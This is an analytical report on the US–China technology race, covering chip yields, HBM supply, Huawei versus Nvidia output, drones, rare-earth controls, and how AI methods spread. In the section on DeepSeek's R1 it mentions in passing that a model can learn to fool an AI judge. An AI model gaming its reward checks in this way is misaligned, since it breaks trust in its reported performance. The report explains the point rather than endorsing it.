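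TSMC had similar trouble much earlier. In 2009 a California jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC agreed to pay TSMC $200 million and give it shares. SMIC later hired Liang Mong Song, a former senior TSMC researcher who had moved to Samsung. Taiwan's Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that he had leaked TSMC secrets to Samsung. The AI Futures Project says Liang and the engineers he brought with him turned SMIC into a global competitor.

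Hardware know-how clearly leaks, and it seems to help most when experienced people bring it with them. In 2021, seven industry experts rated skilled staff about as important to China's chip-equipment makers as investment, blueprints and access to machines for inspection combined. Yet SMIC has fallen further behind TSMC even with such staff and ASML's machines.

### Yield and the process node

A single defect can ruin a chip, and larger chips have more room for defects. Suppose defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. A die, meaning one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, has D × A defects on average if its area is A. The probability that it has none is the yield:

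Y = exp(−D × A)

At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, a die of 665 square millimetres (6.65 square centimetres) has a yield of exp(−1.33), or about 26 percent. A die of 400 square millimetres has a yield of exp(−0.8), or about 45 percent.

Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's last two AI chips. The Ascend 910C, its most capable chip of 2025, contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 contains two of about 400. Epoch AI, a research group that gathers data on AI, thinks Huawei shrank the dies to improve the yield. Many of the older dies reportedly came from TSMC, from which Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers through an intermediary in 2024. The new chip depends much more on SMIC.

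The two percentages understate the saving, because more of the smaller dies fit on a wafer. Ignoring the edges, a standard 300-millimetre wafer fits about 106 larger dies, of which 28 would work, or 177 smaller ones, of which 79 would work. Each chip uses two dies, so the wafer yields 14 chips of the old design or nearly 40 of the new one.

SMIC doesn't publish its defect density, so the 0.2 is only an illustration. Real yields can also be higher than the formula gives, because defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies without defects, and because a designer can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

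Even without defects, an SMIC die would hold fewer transistors than a TSMC die of the same size. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. SMIC's next process, N+4, should increase density by about 20 percent, but TSMC plans 1.6-nanometre production by 2028 and 1.4-nanometre production by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold density advantage through 2030. SMIC could increase density somewhat further with DUV, but it would need even more exposures per layer.

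### High-bandwidth memory

Better logic dies wouldn't raise Huawei's output of its best chips much in 2026, because it doesn't have enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to go with them. An HBM stack works only if every layer and connection works. If each of 12 layers succeeds 97 percent of the time, 69 percent of stacks work. At 90 percent per layer, 28 percent do.

CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (ordinary working memory), is at about the second level. Its HBM3E, the type Nvidia's Blackwell chips use, has a yield of 20 to 30 percent, against about 70 percent at South Korea's SK hynix, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). In tests, it performed closer to SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT plans limited production by the end of 2026 and is building a plant in Shanghai to stack and package HBM.

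CXMT made a profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so a lack of money isn't holding it back. Its success could even slow its switch to HBM, because it can sell nearly all the ordinary memory it makes and had a gross margin of about 85 percent in the first half of the year.

Until now Huawei has filled the gap with foreign HBM. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in late 2024, before the US ban took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Smuggling adds an unknown amount. To estimate it, Epoch AI took two Samsung distributors that allegedly supply China and counted their revenue above normal levels as smuggled HBM, priced at $15 per gigabyte. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

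SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Huawei has also designed its own HBM, with data connections twice as dense as those in the HBM that Korean companies now mass-produce. Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says it is unclear how close the design is to production. The design involves bonding whole wafers together, and *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026) warns that this demands very precise alignment and could lower the yield.

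### Huawei's output and Nvidia's

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, and that Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's confidence interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the figure is 6 percent.

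Epoch AI built up the Huawei figure from the memory available for each chip:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory that Huawei can't legally replace. The estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high. Tom's Hardware reports that no Chinese company can yet make HBM in volume and found no confirmed production at XMC, a smaller manufacturer that Epoch AI counts as a supplier. Leaving out those 240,000 chips would cut Huawei's total by about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 14 percent. Tom's Hardware also describes the 950PR as an HBM chip, but Epoch AI doubts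 this because the memory sits too far from the processor in a purported photograph.

For later years, Epoch AI calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2028 that is around 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of Nvidia's output. The estimates are very uncertain, but Nvidia's lead stays above 20 to 1 across their full uncertainty ranges for 2026 to 2028.

Between 2026 and 2028, Huawei narrows Nvidia's lead in memory supply but falls further behind in chip performance. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese producers and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which together give it nearly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, the memory gap falls to 11 to 1, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte grows to 9 to 1, so its total advantage is still about 100 to 1.

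Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2028 as Chinese companies supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI also modeled an optimistic case for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, compared with nearly 100 million from Nvidia in 2028.

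These figures compare two companies, and the gap between the countries could differ. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's domestic AI chip output, measured in computing power, so including the other Chinese designers would raise the 2026 total to roughly 1.1 million. Nvidia sells to customers in many countries, and some other American companies also make their own AI chips.

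The gap between Huawei and Nvidia also depends on the measure. H100-equivalents measure arithmetic capacity, but a chip generating answers spends much of its time reading the model's weights from memory. In memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from memory, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028 instead of 1 percent. If an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it also provides as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300. But Huawei's weaker software widens the gap by leaving more of each chip idle.

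Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes to Chinese buyers without outperforming Nvidia. Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, said after its autumn conference that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He gave no sales figures and conceded that each Ascend chip is weaker. He also said Huawei has no plans for large exports because it can't meet demand at home.

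### Packaging and stacked chips

Huawei plans to double the performance of its AI chips with each of the next two generations, the Ascend 960 in 2027 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028. SMIC's denser process will increase density by only about 20 percent, so the rest of the fourfold gain must come mainly from larger dies or more dies in each package. The dies and the HBM sit side by side on an interposer, a slice of silicon with thousands of fine wires connecting them. One faulty part or connection can ruin the whole package, and a larger package wastes more good silicon when it fails.

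China has an advantage in packaging because chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu for decades. It even leads in some of the know-how. Tom's Hardware reports that in 2025 Samsung licensed patents from the Chinese memory maker YMTC for a method of bonding wafers together.

Nvidia is also enlarging its packages. Even if Huawei keeps to its plan, the Ascend 970 will arrive about four years after the B200, the Nvidia chip it roughly matches. Huawei also links weaker chips into very large systems, and the one it plans to ship this year will hold up to 8,192. At that size, the chips share connections and can slow one another down, so the benefit depends on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips.

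For the 2030s, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two dies and bonds one on top of the other. This fits more transistors in the same area and shortens the distance some signals travel. Huawei is using it first in a 2026 phone chip and reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre of the chip's footprint. The company aims to reach the density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. The transistors would still be 5-to-7-nanometre class, and Epoch AI expects such a chip to use more power and cost more than a real 1.4-nanometre one.

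Phone chips are a good place to start because they are small. If 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone dies work, the yield formula gives a defect density of 0.26 per square centimetre, at which only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre AI dies would work. If Huawei bonds dies in pairs without testing them first, both have to be good, so about half of the phone pairs would work but fewer than 2 percent of the AI pairs. Testing each die before bonding would avoid most of this loss, but LogicFolding relies mainly on machines that bond whole wafers, including the bad dies. Heat is also a bigger problem for AI chips, which give off hundreds of watts, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

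Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend chip for 2030, two years after Nvidia will reportedly stack dies using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. China can still import most of the machines it needs to bond two layers, but US export controls cover some of the equipment for making the vertical connections through the silicon, which Huawei will need more of if it goes to three layers.

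## Who leads in making drones, ships, minerals and electricity?

China makes more small drones, commercial ships, batteries and rare-earth magnets than the rest of the world combined, and each year it adds far more generating capacity than the United States. It does not lead in making advanced chips.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the United States and its main allies across eight layers of the AI supply chain. China dominates raw materials and connected devices, such as phones, drones and robots, and leads in energy, while the United States and its allies dominate chips, cloud computing and digital applications.

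| Product | China | Others | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small multirotor drones | About 80% of the world market | Three leading US makers produce about 48,000 a year | 2024–25 |
| Commercial ships | More than half of world tonnage | Mostly South Korea and Japan; the US builds about 0.1% | 2024 |
| Batteries | More than three-quarters | Mostly South Korean and Japanese companies | 2024 |
| Refined rare earths for magnets | 91% | 9% | 2024 |
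| Rare-earth magnets | 94% | 6% | 2024 |
| New generating capacity | About 430 gigawatts | US: about 49 gigawatts | 2024 |
| Older types of chip | 40% of capacity | 60% | 2025 |
| Advanced chips | 7 nm lines at Huawei and SMIC | TSMC alone has over 11 times as much capacity, at finer nodes | 2026 |

The drone figures come from *Drones* (2025), by Robert Tollast of RUSI, a London defence think tank, and the chip figures come from Rhodium Group. The shipbuilding shares come from CSIS's *Ship Wars* (2025). The International Energy Agency (IEA) gave the rare-earth figures in its commentary *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*, and it published the battery share in 2025. The two governments' energy agencies reported the new generating capacity.

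Commercial tonnage is an imperfect guide to naval strength. In 2024 the Pentagon counted more than 370 ships in China's navy, against just under 300 in America's, but the American ships are larger on average. Shipyards would matter most in a long war, when navies have to repair damaged ships and replace lost ones. According to CSIS, one Chinese state company built more commercial tonnage in 2024 than the whole American shipbuilding industry had built since the Second World War.

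The electricity figures somewhat overstate China's advantage, because nearly two-thirds of its new capacity was solar, and a gigawatt of solar panels generates much less over a year than a gigawatt of coal or nuclear plant. But China also has many coal plants that run less than half the time. Rhodium Group estimates that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres, more than twice what Rhodium projects for the United States. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing work, so if China had enough chips, those 280 gigawatts would do the work of about 110 gigawatts of Nvidia-equipped data centres, which would still match the United States.

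American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with 140 for Chinese ones, according to *The Weakest Link*, by the advocacy group ARI. For now China has spare power but far too few chips, while American companies have the chips but are waiting for grid connections. Which country benefits depends on whether power plants or chip factories are quicker to build. Lithography forecasts suggest that power plants are, which would favour the United States.

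Batteries link several of these industries, because electric cars and small drones use the same kinds of cell. World battery demand passed 1.5 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Car buyers are therefore paying for factories that can also supply an army. A large supplier can also cut off a customer, as China did in December 2024 when it withheld batteries from Skydio, an American drone maker.

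### The drone war in Ukraine

Ukraine made about 800,000 drones in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and its government planned 7 million for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). Independent analysts in TechRadar's *More than any other country in the world* expect 5 to 6 million. Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Most of these figures are wartime governments' own claims, so they are more reliable as a guide to scale than as exact counts.

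Western armies buy far fewer drones than Ukraine. In August 2025, the British Army received 3,000 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through a video headset. The US military ordered 10,000 that year. Tollast calculates that at Ukraine's rate of loss, these purchases would last several days.

Money and parts seem more likely to limit Ukraine's drone production than assembly capacity. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, published by the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine in January 2026, puts the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year, about twice the number of drones of all types it built in 2025. An FPV drone costs $300 to $400, according to Just Security, so 8 million would cost up to $3.2 billion, though such prices often leave out labour, explosives and control equipment.

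Many of the parts in Ukraine's drones come from China. According to a Ukrainian industry account in ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones*, Ukraine imported 99 percent of its drones whole from China early in the full-scale war, and by 2026 it assembled 99 percent itself. The Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group, reports that local companies now supply nearly all the components. But those components can contain Chinese parts. Ukraine assembles its own flight controllers, the circuit boards that steer a drone, and Tollast thinks many still use processors from Chinese factories.

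Building drones without Chinese parts is possible but expensive. A Chinese flight controller with its motor-speed board costs about $70 from a Ukrainian supplier, while a pair that meets American rules against Chinese components costs about $180. One expert told Tollast that non-Chinese magnets for the motors cost ten times as much. A hobbyist can build a motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the American drone company Unusual Machines, said the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at a low price, which Chinese companies have spent 30 years learning to do.

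China has used its position to favour Russia. In the first half of 2024 it shipped $14.5 million worth of drones directly to Russia, 72 times as much as to Ukraine. Direct shipments are only part of the trade, since both countries also buy through intermediaries. But the bias also appears in sales of Chinese fibre-optic cable, where Ukrainian buyers have lost orders to higher Russian bids after the supplier had accepted theirs.

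Software changed faster than production did. Russia could locate Ukrainian pilots with AeroScope, a device that detects the identification signals of drones made by DJI, the largest Chinese producer. Ukrainian programmers rewrote the drones' firmware, their built-in software, to get around it, and Russian programmers did the same with theirs. Ukrainians also adapted an open-source radio program, ExpressLRS, to use more frequencies, which made the drones harder to jam. By one count, programmers modified DJI's firmware 40 times in two years.

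These changes didn't give either side a lasting lead, because the other side copied or countered them. When jamming got worse, both sides turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable instead of using a radio link. Software can't jam the cable, but these drones require manufacturing kilometres of it.

American drone makers had good software and still did badly. The Teal Golden Eagle had strong encryption and a thermal camera, but it cost $14,800 in 2022, when a DJI drone cost about $5,000 and had a camera with the same resolution but lower sensitivity. Ukrainian units also needed new software or a different antenna immediately, but Western suppliers could take months. The people with the useful know-how in this war were those close enough to the front to see what had stopped working.

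Cheap drones can be cost-effective even when most fail. About 30 percent of first-person-view (FPV) drone sorties succeed, and destroying a tank usually takes more than ten drones. In July 2025, one heavily armoured Russian tank reportedly took 60. Sixty drones at $500 each cost $30,000, while one Spike missile that can hit a tank beyond the operator's line of sight costs about $250,000.

The war therefore supports the case for mass. But China kept selling to both armies, though not equally, so Ukraine's experience doesn't show how quickly anyone could build millions of drones in a war against China.

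### Rare earths as leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals that are not especially scarce but are hard to separate because they are chemically very similar. A refinery splits the mixed ore into individual oxides, and other plants turn those into metal, then alloy powder, then magnets. China's share rises along this chain, from 60 percent of mining to the higher shares in the table above. In 2005, China made only about half of the world's rare-earth magnets.

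On 4 April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for the compounds, metals and magnets that contain them, according to SCI's *Critical mineral export controls put supply chains at risk* (2025). The list includes dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets stay strong when hot. Exports fell sharply that month, even though the rule did not ban them.

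Carmakers ran short of rare earths within weeks. In May, Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift, and several European parts suppliers shut down lines, as CSIS reports in *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. In June, Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said supply was still "hand-to-mouth" and that Beijing was approving licences one at a time, according to Fortune's *Ford CEO says rare earth supply is day to day* (2025).

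In late May the United States restricted sales to China of chip-design software, which American and allied companies almost monopolise. China then in effect traded access to refined rare earths for access to the software. In June the two governments agreed that China would approve rare-earth licences faster, and in early July Washington lifted the software restrictions.

In October 2025 China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed control over goods made abroad, down to products in which Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up 0.1 percent of the materials. The IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment* (2026) estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion of production a year at risk. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule widely, but thinks the threat of selective enforcement may be enough.

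Both sides then backed down, at least temporarily. In November 2025 China suspended the October rules for a year and agreed to issue general licences for gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) explains that Washington held back several tariffs, including an extra 100 percent tariff that was about to take effect. BIS also suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. So China's mineral controls twice helped it win relief from American technology controls.

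China can still restrict mineral exports. In November 2026 it extended the suspension of its new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. It also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January. Sales to American military users remain illegal, according to an analyst in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China also still requires the export licences it introduced in April 2025 for the first seven rare earth elements, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The IEA found that dysprosium and terbium cost about five times as much in Europe as in China in 2026.

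Other countries can build replacement refineries, but it takes them a long time. China had already stopped rare-earth exports to Japan for two months in 2010, during a territorial dispute, according to DW. Japan responded by helping to finance Lynas, an Australian company whose refinery in Malaysia began production in 2013. Lynas didn't produce separated dysprosium there until 2025, 15 years after the dispute. A new rare-earth mine outside China takes about eight years on average, according to an IEA estimate cited by Rhodium Group. Magnet factories are quicker to build. The American company MP Materials, for example, signed a funding deal with the Pentagon in July 2025 and planned to open a large new plant in 2028.

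Price has been as much of an obstacle as technical difficulty. Chinese refiners sell to China's own magnet industry, the world's largest, and can undercut a newcomer that has just paid for a plant. The Pentagon therefore guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price. Governments raised their financing for new critical-mineral projects to $65 billion in 2025, more than four times the 2023 level, according to Hiru News' *China's rare earth curbs put trillions at risk, says IEA*. BOFIT's *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026) notes that refining outside China has begun to grow, though from a small base.

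China's mineral controls do damage sooner than the chip controls but probably won't work for as long. A car factory without magnets stops within weeks, while a country without EUV machines can keep using older ones and falls behind over several years. But a rival with enough money could probably refine its own rare earths by the mid-2030s, before China is likely to have commercial EUV machines. Each time China uses the mineral controls, it also gives other governments more reason to pay for refining elsewhere.

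### Does the larger manufacturer win?

A country can fight a short war with stockpiled weapons, but in a long one it needs to replace them. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that Western countries have left themselves exposed by relying on Taiwan for advanced chips and on China for drone parts, and that they should build up their own supply of both. On this view, better AI models are of little use to an army that can't get the machines to put them in.

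Dan Wang's *Breakneck* (2025) divides technology into tools, written instructions and "process knowledge", which is what workers know from experience and can't easily write down. Workers and suppliers in Shenzhen used skills from making phones to make drones and electric cars. Wang explains that a country that sends its factories abroad loses such skills as its workers retire, which makes manufacturing capacity hard to win back. The United States similarly lost the knowledge needed to make Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads.

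Robots are the main civilian example. Chinese companies make up an estimated 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Replacing the Chinese parts in Tesla's Optimus would raise its cost from $46,000 to $131,000, according to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Rhodium Group. If much of AI's value comes from machines that work in factories and warehouses, the country with cheap robots can use AI in more places and will collect more data for training the next models. But the allies still lead in the chips and software that make a robot useful, and a cheap robot that needs constant supervision won't replace many workers.

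Critics of this position can point out that Ukraine built its drone industry under attack. Its production of FPV drones rose from 3,000–5,000 in 2022 to about 3 million in 2025. Much of that growth was in assembly, so refineries and shipyards are unlikely to expand as fast. But some Ukrainian companies have moved beyond assembly. The Kyiv Post reports that the Pentagon chose two that build drones without Chinese components to compete for contracts. Paying $110 more for a flight controller is a serious problem for a company selling to hobbyists, but a rich country at war could afford it and would have more trouble getting enough controllers.

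Rhodium Group argues that the United States can't match China's scale alone, but that a coalition of allies could if its members opened their markets to one another and bought less from China. China would then lose customers it needs, because its home market can't absorb everything its factories make. Allies could help the United States build ships, since South Korea and Japan build most of those that China doesn't, and South Korea pledged $150 billion towards American shipbuilding in 2025. But US law stops the Navy from ordering ships from foreign yards unless the president makes an exception. Past attempts to move production out of China have achieved little. China's share of smartphone exports fell only from 50 percent in 2017 to 47 percent in 2023.

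Better software could make each machine worth more, which would reduce the value of numbers. For drones that fly only once, a simple formula gives a rough idea of how much:

H = N × p

The number of hits equals the number of drones launched times the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 30 to 60 percent produces as many hits as doubling production. But the rate can't go above 100 percent, so better aim alone can multiply hits by at most 3.3 from a 30 percent start. A rival that builds ten times as many drones with a 30 percent hit rate would still get more hits.

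Software might overcome this limit by changing how armies use drones. For example, one operator could control dozens of them, or a program could choose more valuable targets. So far, only a small share of the drones in Ukraine can lock on to a target by themselves, so there is little evidence either way. Meanwhile, defenders have responded to mass drone attacks by mass-producing interceptor drones. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 a day, and in February these interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shahed attack drones brought down around Kyiv, according to Just Security.

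A country with a large software lead could also use it to attack a rival's factories. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit unknown flaws in computer systems, including those that run power grids and production lines. Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, complained of "one-way transparency", in which the Americans can see China's weaknesses but China can't see theirs. Rhodium Group expects China to have a comparable model within months, so the United States would have only a short time to use such an advantage.

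## How fast do algorithms and code spread?

Rhodium Group expects China to match Mythos within months. This fits the record, because new AI methods have usually reached capable rivals in well under a year. In the first half of 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the test. Rivals seem to have learned mostly from published research, people they hired and seeing what the leaders' products could do. Known leaks and thefts of code appear to have mattered much less.

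### How a rival learns a method

Many of the methods behind today's models are public because their inventors published them. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models still use. With GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI stopped publishing technical details of its leading models, and its American competitors have also become more secretive. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies still describe many of their methods, and they often release code and weights too, so rivals don't have to rebuild the method from a written description.

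Newcomers can get a long way on published work. In November 2025 the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that many Chinese companies had needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and that some had started only after DeepSeek's success (quoted in Willison 2025). But the leaders read the same papers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up, and includes the objection that the leaders can copy from those companies too.

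Staff who change employer take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral, but higher pay mostly draws researchers to the large American companies. According to Epoch AI, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salary is still about twice as high after adjusting for prices, and the vast majority of Chinese researchers who join American institutions stay there. Hiring probably helps the richest American companies more than it helps China.

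ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind another to save energy. They can read American blog posts, hear about ideas that started at San Francisco parties, and train on the same specialised datasets at a lower price. They also benefit from espionage and distillation. ChinaTalk puts China six to seven months behind the US and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months without these advantages. Nobody has observed Chinese companies working in isolation, so the second figure is much less certain than the first.

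A company can also learn just from a competitor's success that a problem has a solution, which can justify spending heavily on that problem. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once Roger Bannister had set it.

Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. It won a scientific contest by a wide margin in November 2020, when DeepMind had given only an outline of the design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, with roughly half the compute. On the contest's proteins, RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a measure of how closely the predicted shape matches the real one, while AlphaFold 2 scored 90 percent. The academics had to work out the details themselves, because DeepMind didn't publish its full method until the day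 they published theirs. Knowing that the problem could be solved helped them, but so did DeepMind's outline and their own long experience with the problem.

### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, the first of the "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that after o1 the top score on its Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason this way. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training data or the way it scored answers, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

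DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. It released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, along with the model's weights and a paper explaining what DeepSeek's researchers had to find out.

They needed a way to score answers. They settled on simple rules for most reasoning problems, such as comparing a mathematical result with the known answer or running a program against tests, because a model can learn to fool an AI judge. They also needed an algorithm that could learn from the scores, and used one called GRPO, which DeepSeek had published in February 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer *i* gets a value that depends on how its reward compares with the rest:

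A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer *i*, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are taken over the group. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the correct answers more likely. GRPO saves a good deal of compute because it doesn't need the second large network that the usual method uses to predict rewards.

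Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent with these two ingredients alone. But the model's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek fixed this by starting with a few thousand worked examples and later adding about 800,000 more. DeepSeek also tried scoring each intermediate step and searching through a tree of possible steps, but gave up on both. The final R1 model scored 79.8 percent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison.

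The well-documented interval of 130 days only approximates the time it took to copy o1. OpenAI had o1 working for some time before announcing it, so the true interval is longer. DeepSeek had been training models on mathematics with GRPO for months before o1 appeared. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek distilled its models, which would have saved DeepSeek some work. An updated R1 from May 2025 scored 142.2 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as the full version of o1 from December 2024, which scored 142.7.

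Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of the announcement. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 24 February 2025, five weeks after R1. If the rumour is true, Anthropic took about ten times as long to turn the method into a product as it did to reproduce it.

According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), o1 led the index for a little over three months, and only GPT-4 has led for longer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median leading model held first place for about seven weeks. Some of this turnover reflects companies releasing models at different times, but no company has kept a method to itself long enough to stay ahead of its richest competitors.

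### Leaked and stolen code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, the program its models use to write and edit software on a customer's computer. A routine release included a debugging file that let anyone recover about half a million lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error and said no customer data had leaked. Programmers copied the code within hours, and some began rewriting it in other languages. Anthropic asked the code-hosting site GitHub to take copies down, but by then it couldn't remove them all.

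The leak doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's position much. In August SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual revenue at more than $65 billion and attributed the growth to coding and similar tasks (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026, *Are Open Models Catching Up?*). Revenue doesn't measure what competitors learned from the leaked code. But the code probably contained little that a serious competitor lacked, since it included no model weights and OpenAI and Google had already published the code of their own command-line coding programs.

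The best-established case of theft is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to the US Justice Department, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one system. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and founded another company in China. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

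The verdict establishes that Ding stole the documents, but no competitor is publicly known to have built anything comparable from them. The theft didn't visibly set Google back. Its Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 149.7. Like ASML's control software, much of what Ding took is of limited use without the hardware it was written for. Stolen model weights would be more useful, because a rival with enough chips could run them immediately.

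These two cases can't show how often theft happens or how much it helps, because a successful spy doesn't end up in court.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on the index and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The test was generous to open models. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

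Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter version. Released on 20 April 2026, it scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150 but below Gemini 3 Pro's 153.5. Gemini 3 Pro had come out on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open model came out.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with a gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For open models as a group, the average lag from January 2023 to October 2025 was 3 months. That group included American models such as Meta's, which used to be among the best.

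The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only the ability to attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. Through most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks testing individual skills, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on the network attacks than a model released seven months before it, and that older model wasn't a leader in cyberattacks even at the time.

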